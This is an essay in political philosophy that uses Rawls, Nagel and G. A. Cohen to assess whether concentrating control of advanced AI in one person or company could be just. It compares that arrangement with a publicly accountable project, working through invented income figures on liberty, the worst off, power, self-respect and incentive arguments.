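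The people under the controller's power don't seem to lose this complaint just because he doesn't try to justify himself. Anyone with power over people seems to owe it to them to rule in their name. If so, a controller who relies on force alone commits a further injustice and is still answerable for the first.

Nagel also expects global justice to develop through powerful institutions that are unjust at first, as he says happened historically when rulers concentrated power and their subjects later demanded a share in it. A defender of Plan B could argue that a sole controller might therefore be the beginning of a just world order. But Nagel says the threat of revolution sometimes made demands for reform credible, and he hopes for institutions that people can take over without destroying them. The controller in Plan B has no revolution to fear, and nobody can take over his position. Plan C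 could create the same central institution, but people outside the home country might later persuade that country's voters to share it.

### Why Rawls denies that a benevolent absolutism is well ordered

Suppose the controller does none of this and treats everyone well. *The Law of Peoples* calls a society with such a ruler a "benevolent absolutism", meaning one that honors human rights and has no aggressive aims but gives its members no meaningful role in political decisions.

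This is possible because Rawls's list of human rights is much shorter than his list of basic liberties. The human rights include subsistence and physical security, freedom from slavery, some liberty of conscience, personal property and equal treatment under the law. They don't include the right to vote, so a controller could respect every right on the list while deciding everything himself.

Rawls says a benevolent absolutism may defend itself against attack because it respects human rights and threatens nobody. But he denies that it is well ordered, so it lacks full standing among other peoples. In his view, a decent legal system has to impose real moral duties, not just commands that people obey out of fear. The law treats people as responsible members of a society only if they have some part in making decisions.

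Rawls's standard of decency requires little political participation. A "decent hierarchical society" need not be democratic, but its government must consult the groups that people belong to, let them dissent and answer their objections seriously. In the worldwide version of Plan B, a controller could set up panels in every country, listen to them and explain his decisions. If he did this sincerely, and officials could not ignore the panels, his regime might come close to meeting Rawls's standard.

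This would be enough for other peoples to tolerate the regime, but not for the regime to be just. Rawls does not want liberal societies to force decent ones to become liberal, and he distinguishes how peoples treat each other from how they treat their own members. Catherine Audard reports that many critics find his standards for toleration too relaxed, because they justify too many limits on human rights. Either way, the distinction does little to justify control by one actor worldwide. Rawls asks outsiders to respect institutions that a people has developed for itself. A company or state that governs everyone has replaced those institutions, and the first principle in *The Law of Peoples* is that peoples are free and independent.

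### Equal political liberty under a foreign controller

The British East India Company shows how little accountability at home can do for people abroad. The company governed large parts of India until 1858, when the British Parliament ended its rule and transferred its powers to the Crown. Parliament had real control over the company, as the public has over the project in Plan C, but Indians had no vote for Parliament before or after the transfer.

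One remedy would be to give everyone in the world an equal vote on who runs the AI project. A home country of 340 million people would have about 4% of the electorate. This is the most literal form of equal political liberty, but the home country's voters would be unlikely to accept it. Nagel thinks rich countries resist strong international institutions partly because these would face demands for democracy and a fairer distribution. A worldwide vote would also need honest elections in countries whose governments don't hold them.

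Each country could instead have one vote, which fits Rawls's idea of equal peoples. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, would then have the same power as India, with more than 1.4 billion, and dictators would vote on behalf of people who had never chosen them.

Preserving each country's power to refuse the controller's AI may be more practical. If a country can remove the AI from its courts and hospitals without ruining itself, its own elections still decide how its institutions work. Its citizens then don't need a vote in the controller's country, just as Canadians don't need a vote in the United States to regulate American banks in Canada. But no country can opt out of a worldwide catastrophe, or of a worldwide ban that the controller enforces on its territory. On those matters, people in other countries who are subject to the controller's decisions have the same claim to a say as citizens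 of his own country.

How countries share the benefits of AI affects whether they keep this power to refuse. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), Dennis, Manning and colleagues distinguish sharing resources such as computing power, giving access to AI systems, and distributing part of the profits. One aim they discuss is helping poorer countries determine their own technological future. Profits could raise the income of the world's poorest from $3,000 to $8,000, but would do little for that aim by themselves. Access to a model can end whenever its owner changes the terms. Computing power that a country holds on its own territory gives it more independence, but it could also help a reckless government build something dangerous.

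Generous payments can reduce a country's independence. Suppose transfers from the controller make up half of a poor country's national income. Its legislators would hesitate to pass any law that might offend him, and they would hesitate more as the payments grew. A treaty could limit this influence by fixing the payments in advance and sending them through a fund that the controller cannot suspend.

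## Comparing what the worst off would get under each arrangement

Once a society has decided which population counts, it can compare what the least advantaged would get under each feasible arrangement. Plan B reaches this stage only if it passes the tests of liberty and opportunity, so the comparison assumes, for the sake of argument, that all three plans pass. It uses the home country's figures, and income is the only primary good it includes.

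### Who the least advantaged are

In §16 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls suggests roughly defining the least advantaged as either everyone with about the income of an unskilled worker or less, or everyone with less than half the median income. He admits that any cutoff is somewhat arbitrary. He also assumes that everyone's health is within the normal range. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Original Position* explains, the difference principle is not an adequate guide to what society owes people with serious disabilities.

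The least advantaged group includes more than the single worst-off person, so its expectations are an average or a total, as *Who are the least advantaged?* (2006) points out. An average can hide large differences within the group. Suppose the controller pays nothing to his critics, who make up a twentieth of the poorest fifth, and about $105,000 to each of the rest. The average is still $100,000. Rawls's first principle would forbid punishing people for their opinions, but the average income alone would not show that the critics had been punished.

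The least advantaged can also be different people under different plans. In §19 of *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of two possible constitutions for colonial India. Under the first, Indians have 120 units of primary goods and the British have 110. Under the second, Indians have 115 and the British have 140. The difference principle favors the second because its minimum is 115 rather than 110, even though the Indians, who are worst off under it, would have more under the first. Similarly, an illustrator who would earn $130,000 under Plan C but fall into the poorest fifth under Plan B cannot object to Plan B by appealing to her own loss, because the principle compares the worst-off positions under each plan. But Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, argues that a justification to each person has to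 take account of whether that person could have been better off.

The relevant measure is the income people can expect over a whole life, so a delay before incomes rise matters. Suppose that under Plan B the poorest fifth live on $30,000 a year for the first 10 of their 50 adult years, while the controller develops the AI, and on $100,000 a year afterward. They average $86,000 a year, slightly more than the $85,000 under Plan C. If they wait one more year, their average falls to $84,600, which is less than they would get under Plan C.

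### Why "better off than today" is not enough

A common argument for concentrated AI is that everyone would be better off than they are now. That is not enough to satisfy the difference principle, which compares each plan with the best available alternative. Suppose the poorest fifth have $20,000 a year today and would have $40,000 under Plan A, $100,000 under Plan B and $85,000 under Plan C. Plan B's advantage for them is the $15,000 a year it provides beyond Plan C, not the $80,000 it adds to their current income. If a version of Plan C that paid them $100,001 were available, Plan B would fail even on the difference principle alone.

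Equal shares are not the right comparison either. Rawls says in §13 of *A Theory of Justice* that how well off people would be under equality plays no essential role in applying the principle. He does use equality to argue for the principle in §36 of *Justice as Fairness*, where he starts from equal shares, lets inequality grow while both rich and poor gain, and stops where the poor would begin to lose. Otsuka objects that nothing requires us to consider the possibilities in that order. Many arrangements leave everyone better off than equality would, including some that raise average income but give the poor less than they could have had, so showing that everyone gains over equality does not identify the arrangement that is best for the poor.

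The result also depends on which arrangements are feasible. Rawls assumes a rough continuum of them and warns that invented numbers can mislead. Between Plans B and C there might be a plan that lets a court overrule the controller on some matters and pays the poorest fifth $96,000. Another might let the public remove him only once every ten years. A defender of Plan B needs economic evidence that no such plan could match its payments. (Whether the alternatives pay less only because the controller refuses to work under them is a separate question.)

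### When the rich and the poor stop gaining together

In §13, Rawls calls a scheme perfectly just if no change in what the better off receive could raise the expectations of the worst off. A scheme is "just throughout", but not perfectly just, if everything the better off receive helps the worst off and giving the better off still more would help the worst off further. A scheme is unjust if the better off have so much that reducing it would help the worst off.

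An invented formula shows how these cases differ. Suppose the controller in Plan B keeps x hundred billion dollars a year, and each person in the poorest fifth gets y thousand dollars, where

y = 60 + 8x − 0.4x².

The poor do best when the controller keeps $1 trillion, which gives each of them $100,000. They each get $90,000 if he keeps either $500 billion or $1.5 trillion. Keeping $500 billion is just throughout because his gains up to that point have helped the poor, but keeping $1.5 trillion is unjust because the last $500 billion costs each of them $10,000. Rawls considers keeping too much a greater fault than keeping too little, even though the poor have the same income in both cases.

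Sometimes a gain for the rich makes no difference to the poor. For such cases, Rawls mentions a fuller version of the principle, which makes the worst-off group as well off as possible, then the next group up, and so on. This version would let the controller keep money that could not help anyone poorer. Rawls doubts that it would matter in practice, because he thinks there would surely be some way to pass on part of a large gain to those who have less.

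People in the middle can also lose while the poorest gain. Rawls thinks that what helps the poorest will usually help the groups just above them, which he calls chain connection, but this fails if the plans have these incomes:

| Invented plan | Poorest fifth | Other four fifths | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $40,000 | $160,000 | $136,000 |
| B | $100,000 | $110,000 | $108,000 |
| C | $85,000 | $140,000 | $129,000 |

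Moving from Plan C to Plan B gives each person in the poorest fifth $15,000 and costs everyone else $30,000 each. There are four times as many people in the second group, so together they lose $8 for every $1 the poorest gain. The difference principle still ranks Plan B first, since Rawls does not let the better off veto benefits for the worst off.

This is a lot to give up, and Rawls considers a more extreme version of the worry in §26, where a billion dollars for the rich depends on a penny for the poor. He again relies on the higher-ranked principles in his reply. With equal liberties and fair opportunity, he argues, open competition among educated people keeps large inequalities in check. In §19 of *Justice as Fairness*, he adds that under these conditions the better off cannot unite and use their market power to raise their incomes. A defender of Plan B can't use this reply, because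 the plan removes the competition. Rawls discusses a milder failure of competition, in which doctors restrict entry to their profession. He would first try to restore competition, but he concedes that we might also have to reconsider the difference principle.

### If the transfers might stop

Suppose there is a chance p that the controller never pays and the poorest fifth get nothing, while Plan C's $85,000 is certain. The expected minimum under Plan B is

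(1 − p) × $100,000,

which is below $85,000 when p is more than 15%. If the poorest fifth would still have $20,000 from other sources, p has to exceed 18.75%.

Over a lifetime, a much smaller yearly risk is enough. If the first year's payment is certain but each later year brings a 1% chance that the payments end for good, the expected yearly average over 50 years is only about $79,000. Plans B and C have the same expected average at a yearly risk of about 0.7%.

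Rawls would not settle the choice by this average. In §26 of *A Theory of Justice* and §28 of *Justice as Fairness*, he discusses the maximin rule, which chooses the option with the best worst outcome. The rule makes sense when people cannot reliably estimate the probabilities, care little about gains beyond what they can be sure of, and could hardly accept some outcomes of the other options. Rawls uses it to choose principles in the original position, not policies, but the choice between Plans B and C is similar in all three respects. Nobody has observed such a controller, so any figure for p is largely a guess. An income of $85,000 is comfortable, and losing all of it would be far worse than missing another $15,000.

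Taken literally, the maximin rule would require rejecting Plan B over a one-in-a-billion risk, which is absurd, especially since Plan C's payments could fail too. Rawls agreed that following the rule in every uncertain choice would be irrational. If good evidence showed that the risk was tiny, the average would be a better guide. But this risk differs from most of the misfortunes that lifetime expectations already average over, such as illness or unemployment. Those usually affect some people while others can still help, whereas the controller could decide to end the payments to all 68 million people in the poorest fifth at once.

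### Why the principle does not apply decision by decision

The difference principle judges institutions by their combined effect, so applying it separately to each decision can hurt the people it is meant to help. Suppose an AI has to make two decisions about payments to two equally poor towns. In the first, it can give $3,000 to each person in the northern town and $9,000 to each person in the southern town, or it can give everyone $4,000. The second decision is the same, but with the towns reversed. If the AI maximizes the smallest payment each time, it chooses equal payments twice, and everyone gets a total of $8,000. If it had chosen the unequal payments both times, everyone would have received $12,000.

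Ulrik Franke discusses this kind of problem in *Rawlsian Algorithmic Fairness and a Missing Aggregation Property of the Difference Principle* (2024). A response, *If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), also argues that applying the difference principle locally is not enough to make a whole society fair.

A sole controller could avoid the arithmetic mistake by having one AI set every tax and payment together. This is an advantage of central control, though the project in Plan C could do the same. But Rawls has another reason for judging institutions as a whole. In §14 of *A Theory of Justice*, he wants public rules that tell people in advance what they will be entitled to, so that if the rules are just and people follow them, the resulting distribution is just too. If an AI recalculated everyone's income each month to keep the minimum as high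 as possible, a student could not know in advance what she would earn as a nurse.

### What people choose behind a veil of ignorance

Researchers have tested whether real people choose the difference principle when they don't know what position they will have. Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, reported 98 experiments with students in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the basic design, each group of five discussed several principles for distributing income and tried to agree on one. The researchers then picked a distribution that fit the group's principle and randomly assigned each student an income class that determined the student's pay.

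Of the 81 groups that reached a decision, only one chose to maximize the lowest income. Ten chose to maximize the average income, and about three quarters chose to maximize the average while guaranteeing a minimum income. At the three North American universities, the mean guaranteed minimum ranged from about $10,300 to $11,300 a year, slightly above the experiment's hypothetical poverty level of $10,000. In Poland, it was about $19,700. Many students wanted to protect the poor without weakening the incentive to work. One student hoped to get rich but did not want to know that others were going without food.

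Later experiments gave similar results. In *Choosing Inequality* (2013), Wolf and Lenger found that participants generally accepted stark inequality if there was a strong income floor. Only about 9% of participants in a study by Traub and colleagues (2005), and 14% in one by Schildberg-Hörisch (2010), behaved as the difference principle requires. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) repeats Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment with AI agents, but AI agents' choices would be poor evidence of what people would accept.

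*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports a result more favorable to Rawls. In five studies with 2,508 participants, people who did not know their own position were more likely than those who did to choose principles for AI that prioritize the worst off. Concern for fairness explained the difference better than politics or attitudes to risk. But the researchers told PsyPost that they had tested only one setting, an AI assistant helping with harvesting. Someone who wants an assistant to help the worst-off worker might still prefer a guaranteed minimum to the difference principle for society as a whole.

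These experiments do not refute Rawls, because the participants knew their own tastes, as in the surveys about elections, and were choosing small payments rather than the institutions they would live under. Rawls also concedes in §40 of *Justice as Fairness* that his principle may have little public support. Still, the results are some evidence against the view that impartial people would naturally arrive at it.

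### Averages, priority and floors

The economist John Harsanyi argued in the 1950s that someone with an equal chance of being anybody would choose to maximize average utility. With the incomes in the table above, his ranking depends on how much extra money matters to people who already have plenty. If every dollar is worth the same, Plan A wins with its average of $136,000. If every doubling of income is worth the same, a random place in society is as good as a certain $127,000 under Plan C, $121,000 under Plan A and $108,000 under Plan B. Plan B comes last either way. (These figures leave out the controller's own income, but even $1 trillion would add only about $2,900 per person.)

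Rawls objects that people behind the veil have no basis for assuming that they are equally likely to be anyone. Johan Gustafsson argues that they would not choose the difference principle. Motchoulski and Smolenski (2019) reply in *Principles of Collective Choice and Constraints of Fairness* that his models treat a collective choice too much like an individual one, and so assume what utilitarians need to prove.

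Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, but that benefits to everyone else still count. Suppose, for simplicity, that a dollar for the poorest fifth counts w times as much as a dollar for anyone else. Plan A is best if w is below about 1.8, Plan C if it is between 1.8 and 8, and Plan B if it is above 8. Most prioritarians would probably choose Plan C, since a weight above 8 seems extreme for people who already have $85,000. Rawls rejects any such weighting in §17 of *A Theory of Justice*. He argues that the better off have already gained from undeserved luck, so valuing further gains to them for their own sake would favor them twice. Harsanyi and the prioritarians, unlike Rawls, would also weigh a loss of political liberty against other gains and losses, so large enough payments could outweigh it.

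Others, such as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, think that what matters is whether everyone has enough. If $30,000 is enough, all three plans pass, and people who then maximize the average, as most of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups did, would choose Plan A. If the minimum is $60,000, Plan A fails, and Plan C has the higher average of the two that remain. If it is $90,000, only Plan B passes. Rawls asks in §38 of *Justice as Fairness* how anyone is to determine the right minimum. If the controller could set it after seeing what each plan would pay, he could make sure only his own plan passed.

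## Counting power and self-respect as well as income

Comparing incomes leaves out much of what the difference principle covers. Rawls measures the position of the least advantaged with an index that combines the primary goods they can expect over a lifetime. The index doesn't need to weigh equal liberties and fair opportunity, because any arrangement judged by the difference principle must already provide them. Rawls explains in §15 of *A Theory of Justice* that income, wealth and the powers of office still vary. Some of the social bases of self-respect can vary too.

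This comparison therefore assumes a version of Plan B that has somehow passed the earlier tests, in which people vote, careers are open, and the controller decides only how the AI economy runs. Marking the plan down here for lost political liberty would count that loss twice.

In §16 Rawls uses income as a proxy for the other goods because he assumes that people with more authority are generally better off in other respects. This shortcut is reasonable in most economies, but it fails under Plan B because the poorest fifth have $100,000 a year and almost no authority over the economy they depend on.

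### Powers of office and the social bases of self-respect

A nurse who can refuse to discharge a patient and a supervisor who can stop a production line both have the kind of power Rawls means. Fair equality of opportunity governs who gets such posts. The difference principle also governs how much authority the posts carry and how widely a society spreads it.

Rawls calls self-respect "perhaps the most important primary good" in §67 of *A Theory of Justice*. It includes both a person's conviction that her plan of life is worth carrying out and her confidence that she can carry it out. Both are easier to sustain if her activities use her abilities and if others appreciate what she does.

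*A Theory of Justice* sometimes treats the feeling of self-respect as the primary good, but in §17 of *Justice as Fairness* Rawls counts only its social bases in public institutions. Suppose the controller gives everyone an AI companion that admires whatever they do, and their self-esteem rises. The index of primary goods doesn't change, because no institution treats anyone differently. An index of feelings would rise, and it would also rank an anxious surgeon below a cheerful servant.

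### How much weight income would need

Dividing each plan's income by $100,000 gives Plan B an income score of 1.00 and Plan C a score of 0.85. For power and self-respect together, suppose Plan B scores 0.20 and Plan C 0.80. If w is the share of the weight that goes to income, the totals are

B: 1.00w + 0.20(1 − w) = 0.20 + 0.80w

C: 0.85w + 0.80(1 − w) = 0.80 + 0.05w.

Plan B wins when 0.75w > 0.60, so w must be more than 0.8. Someone who prefers Plan B must think income matters more than four times as much as power and self-respect combined. With equal weights, Plan C wins by 0.825 to 0.60.

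With larger payments of $1 million a year, Plan B's income score is 10, and it wins if income has more than about 6% of the weight. Rawls gives the basic liberties priority over other goods, but the goods in the index have no such ranking, so enough of one can make up for a shortage of another. If a society decided not to count income above $150,000, income would need about 48% of the weight for Plan B to win, but the society would have to defend that limit.

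Rawls gives little guidance on how to weight the primary goods. In §15 he tells us to ask which combination of them it would be rational for a representative member of the least advantaged group to prefer. This simplifies the task, because only that group's weights matter, but he admits that we still have to rely on intuitive estimates. The economist Kenneth Arrow objected in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice* (1973) that once there is more than one primary good, combining them is in principle as hard as comparing different people's happiness, a comparison Rawls had wanted to avoid.

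One way to avoid the problem is to rank two plans only when one is at least as good as the other on every count. If Plan A scores 0.40 for income and 0.50 for power and self-respect, it ranks below Plan C whatever the weights. But this method cannot rank Plans B and C, because each is better on one count.

Rawls's reply to Amartya Sen suggests another way to set the weights. Sen objected that an index of goods measures the wrong thing, because what matters is what people can do with the goods. Rawls answers in §51 of *Justice as Fairness* that he chose the goods by asking what citizens need in order to use their two moral powers and cooperate as equals. We could choose the weights by the same test. For these purposes, someone with $85,000 probably needs another $15,000 much less than she needs some say over the systems that run her working life. The test therefore favors Plan C, though it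 doesn't give exact weights.

Rawls leaves the details of the index to legislators, who know more about their society than the representatives in the original position do. He counts public services as income along with cash, so free AI doctors would raise a plan's income score.

### Spreading authority at work

The government can redistribute money after a company has earned it, but it can't do the same with authority, which depends on how people organize the work. O'Neill (2008), in *Three Rawlsian Routes towards Economic Democracy*, uses this difference to argue that transfers alone cannot satisfy the difference principle. People at the bottom of a very hierarchical firm still lack power after the government has topped up their wages, and the payments may lower their status. He concludes that justice requires some democracy in economic life. Arnold (2012), in *The difference principle at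 work*, likewise applies the principle to the authority and responsibility that jobs carry. Celentano considers meaningful work as a social basis of self-respect.

O'Neill also grants that legislators will have to trade income against power and status, which weakens his conclusion. If such trades are legitimate, the difference principle forbids hierarchy only when the least advantaged would do better with more power and less money, and that depends on how much weight each good gets. Still, he gives a good reason why nobody can defend Plan B by citing incomes alone.

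He deliberately leaves the form of economic democracy open. Giving every worker an equal vote on everything might reduce efficiency too much, so he suggests experimenting with stronger unions, more discretion for workers over their own jobs, and codetermination. Germany already practices codetermination, with employee representatives on the supervisory boards of large companies.

Rawls left a right to take part in workplace decisions out of his principles because he thought it would require socialism. O'Neill, drawing on the philosopher Joshua Cohen, replies that ownership is a bundle of separate rights, so investors can own a company while its workers share in deciding how to use what it owns. For advanced AI, the bundle includes the rights to collect the profits, train new models, release them, decide which requests they refuse and shut them down. A law could leave the profits with the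 controller but assign some of the other rights to someone else.

Hsieh (2005), in *Rawlsian Justice and Workplace Republicanism*, argues that justice requires protecting workers against arbitrary interference by their managers. He thinks workers therefore need an effective way to contest managers' decisions, but not full workplace democracy.

### When few people are needed to run the AI

Suppose the project that builds the most advanced AI needs only 2,000 people. Giving each of them an equal vote on how to run it would give authority to about one person in 170,000 in a country of 340 million, and these people would probably earn too much to be in the poorest fifth. *Survey Article* (Hsieh, 2008) distinguishes reforms to the content of jobs, to the governance of firms, and to society's control over the means of production. As AI replaces workers, the first two kinds of reform reach fewer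 people, and control by society as a whole becomes more important.

Local panels that review AI decisions could give some authority to many more people. If every adult spent one year of a 50-year adult life on such a panel, a fiftieth of adults would be serving at any time, or more than 5 million people in a country with 265 million adults. They might have plenty to do, since every school has to decide how to use its AI tutors and every hospital when doctors may overrule an AI diagnosis. People who no longer have jobs would also have time to serve.

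But local panels would not share in the largest decisions. A project either releases a model or doesn't, and each person's influence over that choice shrinks as more people take part. This is a reason to give up on sharing the choice only if we measure power in absolute terms. Freeman (2024) argues that the difference principle concerns the position of the less advantaged relative to the more advantaged, not their absolute position. Other scholars dispute this as a general reading, but a relative measure makes sense for power. A person with one of 265 million equal votes is subordinate to no other voter, while under Plan B she is subordinate to the controller.

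Rights of appeal are easier to spread, because the number of people who can contest decisions doesn't depend on how many it takes to make them. Ten people might run a lending system that decides 10 million applications a year, yet every applicant could have the right to an explanation and to a hearing before someone with the power to reverse the decision. Hsieh's proposal for workers therefore extends to AI more easily than a proposal for votes inside the firm. Plan B excludes rights of appeal, because the controller's decisions are final.

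### Charity and reciprocity

In §42 of *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls contrasts two ways of helping the people who have least. A capitalist welfare state pays those who have too little at the end of each period. Rawls fears that some of them will become a discouraged underclass that depends on welfare and takes no part in public life. In a property-owning democracy, capital and skills are widespread from the start. There, the least advantaged do their full share, and society owes them reciprocity rather than charity or pity. According to O'Neill, one of Rawls's objections to the welfare state is that it lacks a principle of reciprocity.

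Income figures can hide this contrast. A woman who owns $2 million in shares with a 5% return gets $100,000 a year, the same as someone in the poorest fifth under Plan B. But she can sell shares to start a business or leave them to her children without the controller's permission.

Whether payments lower recipients' standing probably depends on the terms. If nearly everyone lived on transfers, recipients would not stand out, and few retired people feel ashamed of a public pension. Newhouse's *In Defense of Liberal Equality* argues that cautious people in the original position would put a social safety net among the basic liberties to protect the social bases of self-respect. A payment that people can claim as a right may well express their equality. Under Plan B, they cannot claim it if the controller refuses, which makes it closer to a gift.

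AI also creates a difficulty for Rawls's own account. If the least advantaged deserve reciprocity because they do their full share, it is unclear what they are owed when there is no work for them to do. In §53 he asks whether people who surf all day off Malibu count as least advantaged. He suggests adding leisure to the index, so that those who don't work are counted as having eight extra hours a day instead of the income the poorest workers receive. But he says society must then make sure that people generally have opportunities for fruitful work.

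Unlike the surfer, someone who loses her job to AI didn't choose her extra free hours, so it would be perverse to deduct them from her share. Rawls assumes that citizens are willing to work and to share the burdens of social life, and she may be as willing as anybody. She can also raise children, care for sick neighbors or serve on a panel. Reciprocity is still possible after most paid jobs are lost if society counts such contributions and offers people real chances to make them.

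### What work does to people's moral powers

Oscar Wilde hoped that machines would do all the dull and unpleasant work, and Adam Smith feared that a life spent on a few simple operations would ruin a worker's mind. Hsieh cites both in his survey, and he separates several claims that writers make about work and autonomy. They have very different consequences for AI:

| Claim about work | What would follow for AI |
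|---|---|
| Dull work damages autonomy | Automating dull jobs helps, whoever controls the AI |
| Autonomy fades if people don't exercise it | An assistant that makes every decision could be as harmful as a dull job |
| Good work is one way among several to develop autonomy | People need other demanding activities, but not necessarily jobs |
| Only good work develops autonomy | Losing good jobs does harm that no payment repairs |

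The last claim seems too strong, since people also learn to plan and make judgments by bringing up children or running a club. The other claims are not easy to test. Hsieh mentions research by Melvin Kohn and Carmi Schooler on how work shapes personality, but studies of people with different jobs cannot show what happens to a society in which most people have no job.

Some critics object that AI in the workplace causes domination or alienation, or reduces workers' autonomy. Place (2025) argues in *Can Political Liberals Have a Coherent Position on AI and Work?* that some of these criticisms depend on moral views that a political liberal such as Rawls cannot use to justify laws. Place recasts them as concerns about the moral powers. For instance, a warehouse system that dictates a worker's every movement gives her little practice in making or revising plans. He recommends a social minimum,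 support for workers' voice, and the ability to own property jointly, so that people have a range of options. He would also permit trade-offs, such as a worker accepting closer monitoring for higher pay. Such a trade-off is easier to defend when she can choose among several employers than when one controller sets the terms for the whole economy.

### Self-respect and independence without authority

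Many people care more about their families, crafts or churches than about authority at work, and Rawls's account of self-respect supports them. In §67 he says it is normally enough for self-respect that each person belongs to at least one community that values what she does, however modest her achievements. People still play chess, although computers have beaten the best players for decades. Belonging to a choir might do more for most people's sense of worth than serving on an AI panel.

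O'Neill considers a similar objection and admits that he has no decisive answer. He replies that people spend more time at work than in any other association except the family, and that many of them cooperate most fully with others there. Both points are much weaker if AI does most of the work. But Rawls holds that private communities are enough only when citizens also respect one another in public life. The choir can't give its members a say in rules that the controller makes alone, even if it admires their singing.

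A large income can replace some authority too. Someone who can live well without a job can leave a bullying manager, so she needs a vote on how he runs the office less. Hsieh's survey mentions a basic income as one way to let people turn down meaningless work. Transfers might also buy some independence from the controller. A person who saved half of her $100,000 each year for 20 years would have $1 million before interest, and a 5% return would pay her $50,000 a year if she could invest the money in something the controller didn't control.

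Suppose these considerations raise Plan B's score for power and self-respect from 0.20 to 0.50 and leave Plan C's at 0.80. Plan B then wins if income has more than two thirds of the weight, rather than more than four fifths. That increase seems generous to Plan B, because people under Plan C can have the same families and choirs, and their $85,000 a year is also enough to let them quit a bad job.

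## Whether controllers may demand control as the price of the benefits

The case for Plan B under the difference principle depends on the extra $15,000 a year it pays each person in the poorest fifth, so it matters why Plan C pays less. Perhaps a project works better when one person has the final say. Or perhaps the people who could build the AI would put less effort into a project that the public could take away from them, in which case the controller is causing the shortfall he offers to make up.

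In *Incentives, Inequality, and Community* (1991), G. A. Cohen raises the same problem about high pay. His example is the 1988 British tax cut, which lowered the top rate of income tax from 60% to 40%. Its defenders said that talented people would work harder at the lower rate and that the poor would gain as a result. Cohen grants both claims for the sake of argument and asks whose choices make the first claim true.

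### The kidnapper's argument

Suppose a kidnapper is holding a child, and someone argues to the parents that children should be with their parents, that the kidnapper won't return this child unless they pay him, and that they should therefore pay. If a police officer makes this argument, it may be good advice. If the kidnapper makes it, the premises are just as true, but he ought to be ashamed to say it, because he is the one making the second premise true.

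Cohen builds a test on this example. An argument for a policy fully justifies it only if any member of the society could present it to any other. If the argument predicts how some people will behave, those people must be able to justify that behavior to the rest. Cohen imagines well-paid managers addressing people on low wages or welfare. The managers say that policy should make the worst off better off, that they will work less if the top tax rate goes back up, and that the poor will then have less, so the rate should stay low. Their listeners ask why the managers would work less, since even at the higher rate they would be far better off than anyone in the audience. The managers can't reply that the poor need the inequality, because the managers themselves create that need. Cohen repeats the speech in *Rescuing Justice and Equality* (2008). *Cohen on Justice and Equality reading group (1)*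 (2009), a Crooked Timber blog discussion, describes his complaint about the speech as one of blackmail.

The controller could make a similar speech to a woman in the poorest fifth. He says that institutions should help people like her as much as possible, but that he will work less if the public can remove him, and she will then lose money. She can ask why he would work less, since Plan C would still give him a large salary and an interesting job. His position is weaker than the managers' in one respect, because a sole controller by himself makes it true that she will lose money if the public can remove him. Each manager can say that his own effort hardly affects the economy, although Cohen replies that a member of a large band of kidnappers could say the same.

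Cohen would accept high pay that only makes up for an exhausting job, because it doesn't create a real inequality. But power over everyone else would be an odd way to make up for long hours. Other people threaten to work less without a reward but wouldn't actually do it, so the premise that they need the reward is false. That seems quite possible for people who have given their careers to AI.

The controller could also say that he built the AI and may set whatever terms he likes. Cohen disagrees, but he accepts that his test doesn't refute this claim. Rawls rejects it too, so a controller who relies on it is no longer using the difference principle to defend Plan B.

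### Two readings of "necessary"

The difference principle allows inequalities that are necessary to benefit the worst off. On what Cohen calls the lax reading, an inequality is necessary if the worst off would have less without it, given what other people are willing to do. On the strict reading, it is necessary only if the worst off would have less without it no matter what other people were willing to do.

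Cohen finds support for both readings in Rawls. Rawls approves of incentive payments, which fits the lax reading. But he also says that citizens of a just society act from its principles in their daily lives, and compares them to members of a family who don't want to gain unless the others gain too. Cohen imagines a doctor who could get £40,000 a year but needs only about £15,000 to do the job and make up for its burdens. If she really believed that inequalities must help the worst off, she would take the £15,000 and leave £25,000 for other uses. A review of Cohen's later book, *Rescuing Justice and Equality*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that the worst off would then benefit both from her work and from the money no longer needed to persuade her.

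Suppose that $5,000 of the gap between Plans B and C comes from coordination that goodwill could not replace. For example, one person can settle a dispute in an afternoon, while a publicly accountable project would need a month of hearings. The other $10,000 exists because the controller would work less hard if the public could remove him. If he worked just as hard under Plan C, it would pay the poorest fifth $95,000.

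Plan B's income advantage is the full $15,000 on the lax reading and $5,000 on the strict reading, so Plan B ranks first by income on both. The choice of reading matters more once power and self-respect also count. With the scores used earlier for those goods (0.20 for Plan B and 0.80 for Plan C), Plan B wins on the lax reading only if income gets more than 80% of the weight. The strict reading raises Plan C's income score from 0.85 to 0.95, which raises that threshold to about 92%.

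The lax reading also rewards a controller for refusing to cooperate. If he announced that he would quit under Plan C, and its payments fell to $60,000, Plan B's advantage would grow from $15,000 to $40,000, even though no one in the poorest fifth would get any more under Plan B.

According to *Cohen on rescuing justice from the difference principle (ch. 4)* (Bertram, 2009), Cohen later went further and rejected the difference principle itself as a basic principle of justice, which is the "key shock" of one chapter in his 2008 book. On this view, an inequality that comes from luck in talent remains unjust even if everyone benefits and it is sensible to accept it. The $5,000 might then be a reason to choose Plan B, but it wouldn't make the plan just.

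### Whether the controller can't or won't

The controller may insist that he could not work as well under Plan C, however hard he tried. When Cohen gave his lectures, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler objected that people can't summon every motive at will. Some runners, for instance, need competition to reach their fastest times. Cohen admitted that he had not shown that a large society could get people's best work without unequal rewards. Some founders may likewise be able to do their best work only when a project is theirs.

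Still, the runner wants to run well, and an accountable project could offer its head plenty of chances to do outstanding work and be admired for it. Cohen also doesn't count an inability that comes from habit or from a belief that one is entitled to more. A founder who has never had a boss might be miserable with one, but a society deciding what positions to create doesn't have to treat his habits as permanent.

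The job requires some authority, because nobody can be accountable for a model's safety without the power to delay its release. But a head who can be removed can have that power too.

### Withholding work and withholding machines

Cohen's lectures are about people who withhold their talent, and he sets aside the argument for high returns to capital. An AI controller can withhold chips, data centers and trained models as well as his own work, and Rawls's principles treat withholding those assets differently from withholding work.

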